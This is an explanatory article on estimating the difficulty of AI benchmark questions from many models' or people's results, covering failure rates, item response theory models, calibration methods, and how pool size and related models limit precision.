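# Estimating the difficulty of AI benchmark questions from the results of many models or people

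## What it means for a benchmark question to be difficult

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. They run the model on the set, mark each answer right or wrong, and report the percentage right. This percentage gives a model as much credit for a sum that every other model can do as for an olympiad problem that almost none can. A difficulty score distinguishes the two by giving each question a number, usually calculated from which models or people have answered it correctly.

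Most of the vocabulary comes from educational testing. An *item* is one question, problem or task in a benchmark. A *tester* is a person or model that takes the test and whose answers are used to estimate difficulty. A *response matrix* is a table of several testers' results on several items, with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one. Here is a small invented response matrix.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Items correct |
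|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Tester B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Tester C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tester D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Failure rate | 0% | 50% | 50% | 75% | |

Real matrices are much larger. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected the results of 5,870 language models on the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark, which makes more than seven million cells. Cells can also hold fractions. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran each model up to 32 times on the same item and entered the share of successes. A 1 can also stand for something other than a correct answer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, and for harmful requests a 1 generally means that the model refused,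 so a "difficult" item is a request that few models refuse.

### Three sources of difficulty labels

Experts can also label a question's difficulty without a response matrix. Kordi and colleagues list several labels of this kind: the school grade at which a question belongs, a rating of easy, medium or hard, and the type of thinking the question requires. An expert can supply these labels before anybody has attempted the question, which is useful for a new benchmark. But the labels are coarse, experts' time is expensive, and experts usually have a human student in mind.

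Features of the text are easier to measure. A program can count the words in a question or the steps in its worked solution. Length is a plausible sign of difficulty but not a reliable one, since it can work on one maths benchmark and fail on another. In GSM8K, Kordi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the number of reasoning steps and the difficulty implied by models' results (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). In MATH, a set of competition problems, the same correlation was −0.08.

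The remaining option is to estimate difficulty from observed results. The evidence could come from a single model, such as its success rate or its confidence in its answers. But a model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right, so Kordi and colleagues prefer the pattern of successes across many models. This requires running all of those models on the questions first.

### The failure rate and where it breaks

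The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of testers who miss it, shown in the bottom row of the response matrix. If three testers in four miss item 4 and two in four miss item 2, item 4 is harder. Educational testing long relied on the opposite figure, the proportion of examinees who answer correctly. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, credit this older approach with thousands of excellent tests, including every important one up to the end of the 1960s.

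Sun and colleagues object that a failure rate leaves out how capable the failing models are. In the table, items 2 and 3 both have a failure rate of 50%, but the two weakest testers failed item 2, whereas tester B, one of the two strongest, failed item 3 and the weaker tester C passed it.

When every tester has attempted every item, the failure rate is a reasonable way to rank items by difficulty. If all items also separate strong testers from weak ones equally well, difficulty rises as the proportion correct falls, a relation that Hambleton and Jones take from the psychometrician Frederic Lord. Items 2 and 3, which have the same failure rate, are also tied under the simplest statistical model. (Richer models treat the odd pattern on item 3 as a separate property of the item, its discrimination.) *RIDE* (2025) offers some evidence from practice. On 2,000 maths questions, the error rate of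 35 models correlated with human difficulty ratings about as strongly as did a difficulty score from item response theory, the family of statistical models explained in the next section.

Comparing failure rates becomes unreliable when the table has missing entries. Suppose that only testers C and D had attempted item 2, and only A and B had attempted item 4. Item 2 would then have a failure rate of 100% and item 4 one of 50%, so their order would reverse even though neither item had changed. Missing entries are common. In Kordi and colleagues' data, not every model had run on every benchmark, and the number of models varied from 4,354 on one dataset to 5,870 on another. A 40% failure rate on each of those two datasets would therefore come from different sets of models.

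The other problem is that the testers may be unusually strong or weak as a group. The set of testers used to compute a difficulty score is its *pool*. Item 2 has a failure rate of 0% if the pool is only A and B, and 100% if it is only C and D. In a less extreme example from Baker's *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001), 30% of a low-ability group and 80% of a high-ability group answer the same item correctly. A failure rate of 0% or 100% also doesn't show how far the item's difficulty is from the pool's ability. All four testers solved item 1, so it is probably easy for them, but the table doesn't show how much harder it could have been before the weakest tester failed.

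Hambleton and Jones point out that these simple statistics work best when the sample resembles the population the test is meant for. A school board can try to arrange that, since next year's pupils will be a lot like this year's. It is harder for people who evaluate AI models, because next year's models will probably be stronger than any in today's pool.

### One scale for testers and items

The solution is to estimate the strength of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, on a single scale. *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with two quiz players, Ken, who is good at trivia, and Burt, who is not. Each player has a position on the scale, called his *ability* and written θ (theta). Each question has a position on the same scale, called its *difficulty* and written b. The gap between them, θ − b,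 determines the chance of a correct answer.

A gap can be any number, positive or negative, whereas a chance has to lie between 0 and 1, so something must convert one into the other. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here e is the constant 2.718. With a gap of 0, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. With a gap of 1, e^(−1) is 0.368, and 1 / 1.368 is 73%. With a gap of 2, the chance is 1 / 1.135, or 88%. The curve is S-shaped, steepest in the middle and flat at both ends, so once a tester's ability is well above the item's difficulty, each further increase in ability raises the chance by less.

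The unit of the scale is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance of success gives odds of 1, which is 0 logits. Each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Ability minus difficulty, in logits | Odds of a correct answer | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 12% |
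| −1 | 1 to 2.7 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

In an example from Rodriguez and colleagues, Ken has an ability of 4 and Burt an ability of 2. On a question of difficulty 2.5, the curve gives Ken an 82% chance of answering correctly and Burt a 38% chance. On a question of difficulty 6.5, their chances fall to 8% and 1%. The gap in ability is the same, but a benchmark full of such hard questions would barely show it because both men would score near zero.

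The shared scale compensates for many of the missing entries in a response matrix. In the earlier case, only C and D attempted item 2, and both failed. Their results on the other items put them low on the scale, and two failures by weak testers are only mild evidence that an item is hard, so the difficulty estimate for item 2 falls. This works only if the testers have some items in common, directly or through a chain of other testers. Otherwise, an assumption has to link them. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), a collection of datasets with difficulty labels, draws partly on the results of mathematics competitions, which a student usually enters only once at a given level. To put problems from different years on one scale, it assumes that the ability of the entrants at each level is the same from year to year. If one year's entrants were stronger, that year's problems will look easier than they are.

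The formula does not fix where zero lies. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so the predicted chances, unchanged. By convention, zero usually marks the middle of some group, often the average tester in the pool, and in practice Baker expects most values to fall between −3 and +3. A difficulty of 1.2 therefore means little unless the pool is specified.

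### The pool and the target model

Researchers estimate a difficulty score from the results of a pool of testers. Someone who looks up the score generally wants to apply it to their own model, the *target model*, which may or may not have been in that pool. Almost all problems with difficulty scores arise between estimating the score and applying it.

In theory, an item's difficulty does not depend on which group of examinees is used to estimate it. Baker describes two groups who answer the same item, one with abilities from −3 to −1 and the other from +1 to +3. The weak group traces the lower part of the item's curve and the strong group the upper part, but fitting the curve to either group gives the same difficulty, −0.39. Psychometricians call this group invariance, and it is the main advantage of the shared scale over the failure rate. Baker warns that real estimates vary from sample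 to sample, and that invariance fails if the item measures a different trait in the new group or if the test does not suit that group. Hambleton and Jones add that it holds only where the statistical model fits the data. It is therefore uncertain whether difficulties estimated from last year's language models, or from human students, apply to a language model that nobody has tested yet, since it may not belong to the same population.

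To follow six models through their initial training, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated question difficulties from 102 other models. They excluded close relatives of the six, as well as models that had been trained further after the initial stage, because the six had not been. This follows older advice from human testing that the people used to estimate difficulty should resemble the people the test is meant for.

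Kordi and colleagues checked their scores on the Qwen3 models, which were not in the pool. They sorted each dataset's items into ten bins by difficulty, and the new models' accuracy fell as the bins got harder. This supports the scores on average. But a bin holds anything from dozens of items to more than a thousand, so its average accuracy can follow the expected trend even when many individual items are misplaced for a given model.

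The make-up of the pool can also affect the difficulty estimates. When *RIDE* recalculated its estimates from only the 11 Qwen models among its 35, their rank correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.34 to 0.28, and the new estimates agreed poorly with the models' empirical accuracy. *RIDE* attributes this to the small number of models, but the 11 also all came from one family, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

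### A short history

The ideas behind these scores predate the AI models researchers now apply them to. Baker traces item response theory to a 1943 paper by D. N. Lawley. Frederic Lord made the case for it in a doctoral thesis, published as a monograph in 1952. According to Hambleton and Jones, he argued that a person's score depends on which test they take, while their ability does not. In technical reports of 1957 and 1958, Allan Birnbaum introduced the logistic curve, which biologists had long used to describe the growth of plants and animals. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the version described above, which gives each item a single number. The theory required too much calculation for routine use until computers became common.

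Chess players arrived at much the same curve while working on a different problem. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised a rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and the world federation in 1970. In its usual modern form, a lead of 400 rating points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so one logit is about 174 points. The statistician Mark Glickman later extended the system to track how uncertain each rating is. His Glicko-2 system can rate benchmark problems if one treats each problem as an opponent that wins whenever a tester fails to solve it.

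Researchers in language processing adopted item response theory much later. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, believed they were the first to do so, though they mention a 1999 study that had applied a related model to the labels of four annotators. They recruited about 1,000 crowd workers for each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs, and asked them whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They then estimated a neural network's ability on a scale built from the workers' answers. On pairs where all the original annotators had agreed that the second sentence followed, the network was right 96.5% of the time, yet its estimated ability was slightly below the average worker's because nearly everyone found these pairs easy. On contradictions where one annotator had dissented, it was right only 78.9% of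 the time but still ranked above 96% of the workers.

Other studies have used answers from models instead of people. In 2021, Rodriguez and colleagues used the answers of 161 question-answering systems from a public leaderboard to 11,873 items. At the same conference, *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* compared 29 datasets using the answers of 18 language models. Difficulty estimated this way measures how hard an item was for other models, whereas human answers had let researchers see where a system ranked among people.

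## How item response theory turns answers into difficulty scores

The logistic curve from the previous section is the simplest item response theory (IRT) model. It is called the Rasch model or the one-parameter logistic model (1PL). Under the 1PL, every item's curve has the same steepness and runs from 0% to 100%. Other IRT models relax these restrictions by adding parameters.

| Model | Chance of a correct answer | Estimated for each item |
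|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))) | b |
| 1PL with guessing | c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))) | b (the researcher sets c in advance) |
| 2PL | 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) | a, b |
| 3PL | c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) | a, b, c |
| 4PL | c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) | a, b, c, d |

Changing the difficulty, b, slides the curve left or right without changing its shape. The 2PL adds *discrimination*, a, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The curve's steepest slope is a/4, which is 25 percentage points per unit of ability when a is 1 and 50 points when a is 2. If a is close to 0, the curve is almost flat and the item barely separates strong testers from weak ones. As *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, the 2PL still puts testers in the same order on every item, since higher ability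 always means a higher chance of success. The order of items can differ between testers, however, because curves of different steepness cross.

The guessing parameter, c, sets the curve's lowest probability of a correct answer. On a question with four options, a test-taker who knows nothing still has about a 25% chance. With c at 0.25, the curve runs from 25% to 100%, and a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, instead of 50% without guessing. The 3PL estimates c for each item from the answers. In the 1PL with guessing, the researcher sets c beforehand, for example to one divided by the number of options, and estimates only b for each item.

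The 4PL also lowers the curve's ceiling to d for items that even excellent test takers sometimes miss, perhaps because the wording is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. *py-irt* (Lalor and Rodriguez, 2022) describes a related curve with a ceiling but no guessing floor, which Rodriguez and colleagues had designed for unanswerable questions.

### The zero point and the unit

The 1PL's predictions depend only on the gap θ − b, so only that gap is *identifiable* from the answers, and the zero point of the scale is set by convention. In the 2PL, the unit of the scale is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and every difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves all the predictions unchanged. The usual remedy is to give the testers' abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes.

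This convention ties the difficulty numbers to the pool. Suppose that researchers add stronger models and the average ability rises by one unit. If they again put zero at the average, every item's difficulty drops by one, although no item has become easier. Scores from two separate calibrations are therefore not comparable until somebody aligns them through shared items or testers. (*Calibration* means estimating item difficulties from a response matrix.)

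### From answers to estimates

Calibration starts from the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed answers under some proposed abilities and difficulties. Each cell of the response matrix contributes one factor. If a tester of ability 0.5 attempts an item of difficulty 0, the 1PL gives a 62% chance of success, so the factor is 0.62 for a correct answer and 0.38 for a wrong one. The likelihood is the product of all the factors:

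L = ∏ P^y × (1 − P)^(1 − y)

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying the factors assumes *local independence*, which means that once a tester's ability is known, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. Questions about the same passage could violate this assumption. In practice, software adds the logarithms of the factors because the product of thousands of fractions is too small for a computer to represent accurately.

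The most direct method is joint maximum likelihood, which searches for the abilities and difficulties that together maximize the likelihood. A program can improve the difficulties while holding the abilities fixed, then do the reverse, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. In the 1PL, the best difficulty for an item is the one at which the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number. For example, four testers with abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 have chances of 18%, 38%, 62% and 82% of solving an item of difficulty 0, so the expected number of correct answers is 2. An item that two of them solved therefore gets a difficulty of 0.

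Joint maximum likelihood exaggerates differences in difficulty when a test has few items. Suppose a test has two items, with true difficulties of 0 and 1. Among testers who solve exactly one of them, the 1PL implies that 73% solve the easier one, whatever their abilities. The method must also estimate an ability for each of these testers, and the best fit is halfway between the two estimated difficulties. To match the 73% success rate, the easier item must be one logit below that midpoint and the harder item one logit above it, so the estimated difficulties are two logits apart when the true gap is one. Adding testers doesn't fix this, because each one adds another ability to estimate.

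Chen and colleagues explain that this problem fades when there are many testers and many items. They also explain that, for a suitably constrained version of the method, the error shrinks as the smaller of the two counts grows. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) argues on similar grounds that the method deserves a better reputation. AI benchmarks often have thousands of items, so the number of testers usually limits accuracy.

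An alternative, conditional maximum likelihood, works directly from shares like the 73% above, which do not depend on ability. It applies only to the Rasch family. The most common method today is *marginal* maximum likelihood, which treats the testers as random draws from a population, usually one with normally distributed abilities. It estimates the difficulties without committing to a single ability for each tester. The standard algorithm begins with rough difficulties and alternates between two steps:

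1. For each tester, calculate how probable every level of ability is, given the tester's answers and the current difficulties.
2. Choose the difficulties that best fit the answers, averaging over those possible abilities.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, used marginal maximum likelihood to fit 2PL curves to the answers of 71 language models on medical questions. The assumption that abilities are normally distributed is convenient, but it may not hold for a pool of language models. For example, the abilities of eight leading models and four small, old ones would form two clusters.

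Bayesian methods add a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone sees the answers. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the *posterior*, the distribution of plausible values after seeing the answers. The posterior provides both an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. Software approximates the posterior because nobody can calculate it exactly for realistic datasets.

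Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a long series of possible abilities and difficulties, with more probable values drawn more often. The average of an item's difficulty draws is its estimated difficulty, and their spread shows the uncertainty. Hofmann and colleagues fitted 2PL curves to their pool this way. MCMC is flexible but slow, as Bürkner (2019) acknowledges in *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan*.

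Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution. In the version that *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) describes, each ability and difficulty has its own normal distribution, and the software adjusts the means and widths until the combined distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) found this approach orders of magnitude faster than MCMC and equally accurate. Lalor and Rodriguez used it in their free software package, py-irt. With a graphics processor, py-irt fitted simulated matrices of more than 100,000 items and 100 test-takers in under a minute, while a popular older package could not reliably handle more than 1,000 items.

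### Items that everyone or no one solves

If all four testers in the earlier example solve an item, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of its difficulty. The expected number of correct answers would have to reach 4, but it only approaches 4 as the difficulty falls towards minus infinity. Similarly, the estimated difficulty of an item that nobody solves goes to plus infinity. *On multidimensional item response theory* (2007) notes that there is also no finite ability estimate for a tester whose answers are all right or all wrong.

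A prior keeps these estimates finite, but it also largely determines them. Suppose the prior for difficulty is a normal distribution centred on 0. For the item that all four testers solved, the same answers give a most probable difficulty of about −1.2 with a prior standard deviation of 1, and about −2.9 with a standard deviation of 3, the value used in one of Bürkner's examples. With a standard deviation of 1,000, as in a code example from Lalor and Rodriguez, the most probable difficulty is about −13.

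Bürkner prefers hierarchical priors, which estimate the standard deviation of the difficulties from the whole set of items. Each difficulty estimate then moves towards the average by an amount that depends on how much the items seem to vary. This makes the estimates less sensitive to extreme patterns of answers, and the researcher doesn't have to choose the standard deviation by hand. The method cannot show which of two items that everybody solved is easier.

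### Why the 1PL ranks items exactly as the failure rate does

People often recommend IRT on the grounds that it considers who failed an item and not just how many did. For the 1PL with a complete response matrix, this is wrong. The logarithm of the 1PL likelihood simplifies to:

log L = Σ (θ × tester's total) − Σ (b × item's total) − Σ log(1 + e^(θ − b))

The first sum runs over testers, the second over items and the third over all cells. A tester's total is the number of items they solved, and an item's total is the number of testers who solved it. The formula depends on the individual answers only through these totals. Statisticians call an item's total a *sufficient statistic* for its difficulty because, once the total is known, knowing which testers solved the item adds no information about b.

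The 1PL and the failure rate rank items identically because all the items face the same testers and each item's difficulty is set so that the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number. Items with fewer correct answers get higher difficulties, and items with the same number get the same difficulty. Tied items also stay tied in a Bayesian fit that uses the same prior for every item. The 1PL score is therefore the failure rate on a stretched scale, which explains why *RIDE* found that the two matched human difficulty ratings about equally well.

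*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the number of correct answers contains all the information about a test taker's ability, the items must follow the Rasch (1PL) model. The same algebra applies with test takers and items swapped, so treating a failure rate as a complete summary of an item's difficulty assumes the Rasch model.

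Published scores sometimes differ between questions that should tie. In an example from Lalor and Rodriguez, two of four testers solved question 2 and two solved question 3, but py-irt's 1PL difficulties for them are 0.71 and −0.31. An exact fit would give both questions the same difficulty, so the gap of about one logit comes from the approximate fitting procedure. *RIDE* also used py-irt's variational 1PL, and the same kind of error may explain why two of its questions have equal accuracy but different scores.

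### When it matters who solved an item

The four testers from before have fixed abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Only the two strongest solve one item (the top-two item), and only the two weakest solve another (the bottom-two item). The 1PL model gives both items a difficulty of 0. At that difficulty, the bottom-two pattern has a probability of only 0.5%, compared with 26% for the top-two pattern. But the top-two pattern is about 55 times as likely at every possible difficulty, so this ratio does not affect the choice of b.

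In the 2PL, both the number of solvers and the sum of their abilities matter. The sum is 2 for the top-two item and −2 for the bottom-two item. Without a prior, the best-fitting discrimination for the top-two item is infinite, because a vertical step between the weaker and the stronger pair predicts every answer perfectly. For the bottom-two item, the best-fitting curve slopes downwards. Most applications require discrimination to be positive, and a prior can keep it moderate. With a standard normal prior on the logarithm of a, the most probable discriminations are about 2.2 for the top-two item and 0.39 for the bottom-two item.

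| Tester's ability | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL, both items | 18% | 38% | 62% | 82% |
| 2PL, top-two item (a = 2.2) | 4% | 25% | 75% | 96% |
| 2PL, bottom-two item (a = 0.39) | 36% | 45% | 55% | 64% |

Both items still have a difficulty of 0, because the patterns are symmetrical around the middle of the scale. The curves differ only in steepness.

A pattern like the bottom-two item's often indicates a faulty question. Under the Rasch model, test-takers who answer an item correctly should tend to have higher total scores. Truong and colleagues used violations of this and similar rules to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, and experts who reviewed the flagged questions confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. Hofmann and colleagues also found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer labels.

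When the model allows for guessing, an item's estimated difficulty depends on who solved it, even if all items discriminate equally. Suppose that both items have four options and c is fixed at 0.25. Under the 1PL with guessing, the top-two item has a difficulty of about 0.3. The bottom-two item's difficulty goes to infinity, because the likeliest explanation of its answers is that nobody could do it and the two weakest testers guessed luckily. (A prior would again keep the estimate finite.) Weak testers' successes are more likely to be guesses, so they lower an item's estimated difficulty less.

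Missing answers have a similar effect in the ordinary 1PL. Suppose only two testers attempt an item and one solves it, so its failure rate is 50%. Its difficulty is −1 if they are the two weakest testers and 1 if they are the two strongest. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) shows that the errors of the estimates still approach a normal distribution when each tester attempts each item with only a small probability. That result assumes the gaps are random, which may not be true if developers choose which benchmarks to run their models on.

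The 2PL's extra flexibility may barely change the ranking of real items. In the medical study by Luo and colleagues, difficulty correlated with failure rate at 0.96 to 0.98.

### How difficulty and discrimination trade off

The 2PL multiplies discrimination (a) by the difference between ability and difficulty (θ − b), so different pairs of a and b can fit the same answers. Suppose everyone in the pool has an ability close to 0 and 12% of them solve an item. The curve must then pass through 12% at an ability of 0, but many pairs of a and b produce such a curve.

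| Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance at ability −1 | Chance at ability 0 | Chance at ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 5% | 12% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8% | 12% | 27% |

The pool's answers are not enough to show which of these rows is correct. A prior that favours discriminations near 1 would select the middle row, so the item's difficulty of 2 would come from the prior. The rows give similar predictions for testers like those in the pool, but for a much stronger model the predicted chance of success ranges from 27% to 88%. Choosing between the rows on evidence would require answers from testers with a wider spread of abilities.

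If the rows describe three different items, they also show why 2PL difficulty does not rank items in the same order for every tester. The item with a difficulty of 1 has the lowest difficulty of the three, yet it is the hardest for a tester of ability −1. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a tester has a 50% chance of success, and the order of items by difficulty need not match their order for a particular tester. Bürkner recommends a prior that allows difficulty and discrimination to be correlated across items, since there is no reason to assume beforehand that they are independent.

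### PSN-IRT, a neural variant

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated the parameters of the 4PL with PSN-IRT, a system of two separate neural networks. One takes a language model's identifier and outputs its ability. The other takes an item's identifier and outputs its difficulty, discrimination, guessing rate and ceiling (which they call feasibility). The 4PL formula combines these five numbers into a chance of success, and training adjusts both networks to predict the observed answers. The training objective is the negative log-likelihood, so PSN-IRT is new in how it finds the parameters. Neither network receives the question's text, and scoring a new item requires retraining. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the item identifiers with numerical representations of the text, the predictions got slightly worse.

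Zhou and colleagues applied PSN-IRT to the results of 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. After training on 60% of the answers, it correctly predicted 80% of a held-out set, compared with 71% to 72% for conventional methods of fitting the 4PL. The additional parameters contributed little to this accuracy. PSN-IRT's 1PL, 2PL and 4PL versions reached 79.5%, 75.6% and 80.0%, and conventional fits did not improve steadily from 1PL to 4PL either. They also report a more stable ranking of the models. The rankings from two halves of the test data had a perfect rank correlation, compared with 0.97 for most of the conventional methods, a difference of one swapped pair among the 12 models.

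The item parameters differ between benchmarks. TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions, has the highest average difficulty, at 0.65, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, has the lowest, at −1.16. Average guessing rates are about 0.25 on the multiple-choice benchmarks ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU, close to chance with four options. One psychology question has a guessing rate of 0.75. Because its text is available online, Zhou and colleagues suspect that models had seen it in training. They also found that very easy and very hard items tend to have low discrimination.

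Zhou and colleagues find that question difficulties rarely exceed 1, while leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 have abilities above 3. They conclude that even the hardest questions are far below the level of the best models. But the 4PL can account for a strong model's failure with either a high difficulty or a low ceiling. TheoremQA's average ceiling is 0.50, so even a model of unlimited ability would be expected to miss half of its questions. Zhou and colleagues attribute low ceilings mostly to vague or faulty questions, but some of those questions may have been too hard for all 12 models. Twelve answers per question are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

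The single ability score is also questionable because the benchmarks range from programming to Chinese general knowledge. Luo and colleagues fitted each medical topic separately because they consider it a mistake to use one ability score for several distinct domains. Hofmann and colleagues tried a single scale for all six of their benchmarks and got worse results than with a separate scale for each.

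## Calibrating on a pool of language models

Researchers usually get a response matrix for language models from a public leaderboard, from the records of agent benchmarks, or by running a chosen set of models themselves. The source determines which models are in the pool and how many.

### Where the answers come from

The largest pools come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of downloadable models that Hugging Face has since archived. It recorded each model's result on each question. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 of its models, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) used nearly 6,500 entries. The leaderboard lacks closed models, which developers offer only through a website or programming interface, and models released after it was archived. On the multiple-choice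 benchmark MMLU, it recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer option, without letting the model reason first. These results therefore don't show how hard a question is for a model that reasons before answering.

HELM, a Stanford University evaluation project, includes closed models but covers far fewer models overall. The snapshot that Takayama and Shimizu used has 79 entries, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 from 2023 and early 2024.

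More recent results come from agent benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task with tools. Sun and colleagues took theirs from the leaderboard HAL, which covers 15 to 66 closed models depending on the benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, assembled a larger collection of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, with results from 497 agents. Each agent combines a model with a *scaffold*, the software through which the model acts, so its ability reflects both. The 415,470 recorded outcomes cover fewer than one in six of the possible pairs of agent and task.

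Researchers who run the models themselves get a complete matrix of results and can choose which models to include, even closed and recent ones, but this is expensive. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that ten attempts at each of 100 agent tasks would take about 100 million input tokens. Pools built this way tend to be small. Zhou and colleagues used 12 models, as did Sun and colleagues for the non-agent part of a calibration of 25 benchmarks. More sharing of item-level results would help, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues with examples from a collection called OpenEval.

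### How pool size limits precision

The 1PL sets an item's difficulty so that the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number, so a few lucky or unlucky answers can distort the estimate.

The number of correct answers to a question varies by chance. A tester with probability p of answering correctly contributes a variance of p(1 − p). If the testers are independent, these variances add up to S = Σp(1 − p), and the number of correct answers typically differs from its expected value by about √S.

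The other is how strongly the expected number depends on difficulty. The slope of the logistic curve is also p(1 − p), so raising an item's difficulty by a small amount lowers the expected number of correct answers by S times that amount. Dividing the typical miss by this slope gives the standard error of the difficulty:

SE(b) ≈ √S / S = 1 / √Σp(1 − p)

For 12 testers who each have a 50% chance of answering correctly, S is 3. The number of correct answers typically differs from the expected 6 by about 1.73, and raising the difficulty by one logit lowers the expected number by about 3. The standard error of the difficulty estimate is therefore 1.73 / 3, or 0.58 logits. The table gives the standard error for other pools.

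| Testers | Each has a 50% chance | Each has a 90% chance | Each has a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 2.90 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many testers. An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the true value, so an estimate from 12 testers can easily be off by a logit. Comparisons between items are less precise because both estimates are uncertain. With 12 testers, the standard error of the difference between two items is 0.82 logits, so the items must be about 1.6 logits apart to be ordered with 95% confidence. For comparison, most difficulties fall within a range of about six logits.

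Difficulty estimates are least certain for very easy and very hard items, because nearly every tester gets the same result. The right-hand columns are still too optimistic for small pools. If 12 testers each have a 90% chance of solving an item, there is a 28% chance that all of them solve it, in which case the 1PL has no finite difficulty estimate without a prior.

The formula also assumes that the test-takers' abilities are known and that every item has the same discrimination. Estimating abilities and discriminations adds error. For language models, though, the most doubtful assumption is that the test-takers are independent.

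### Related models are not independent testers

Two models of equal ability can still differ on a particular question, perhaps because one was trained on a similar question. If these differences are unrelated across models, they average out over a large pool. But many models on a leaderboard are modified versions of the same base model and share its training data. If the base model memorized a question, the modified versions will probably also get it right, and the question will look easier than it is for other models.

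A large pool of models can contain a lot of overlap. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted 2PL curves to the answers of 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on all 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set, which spans 57 subjects. The 1,000 entries contain 869 distinct checkpoints (saved sets of model weights) and cover only 50 combinations of base family and size. Paquin and Jain consider this redundancy "harmless for item parameters estimated from a thousand models", but they warn that it inflates any statistic that counts models.

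A rough calculation can test this view. If all the models in each of the 50 combinations gave identical answers, the pool would effectively contain 50 testers, and the standard error at a 50% chance would be 0.28 logits instead of 0.06. Real models in the same combination are less alike than that. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, N testers in groups of m are equivalent to N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent testers, where ρ is the correlation between group members' answers. Here ρ should include only the similarity that remains after accounting for ability. The next table assumes 50 equal groups of 20 models.

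| Correlation between relatives (ρ) | Equivalent independent testers | Standard error at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.28 |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of a large pool. Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used. In Paquin and Jain's results, difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.24, so an error of 0.28 would barely change the overall order of MMLU's questions. It would matter for questions of similar difficulty. With 50 effective testers, two questions have to be about 0.8 logits apart before the pool can order them reliably, compared with less than 0.2 for 1,000 independent testers. (These figures carry over only roughly to a 2PL scale, where an item's precision also depends on its discrimination.)

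As a check, Paquin and Jain split the pool at random into two halves of 500 models and calibrated each separately. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992, but the correlation would be high whether or not quirks shared within a family of models distorted the scores, because a random split puts related models in both halves. If a family of 20 models memorized a question, about ten of them would be in each half, and the question would look too easy in both.

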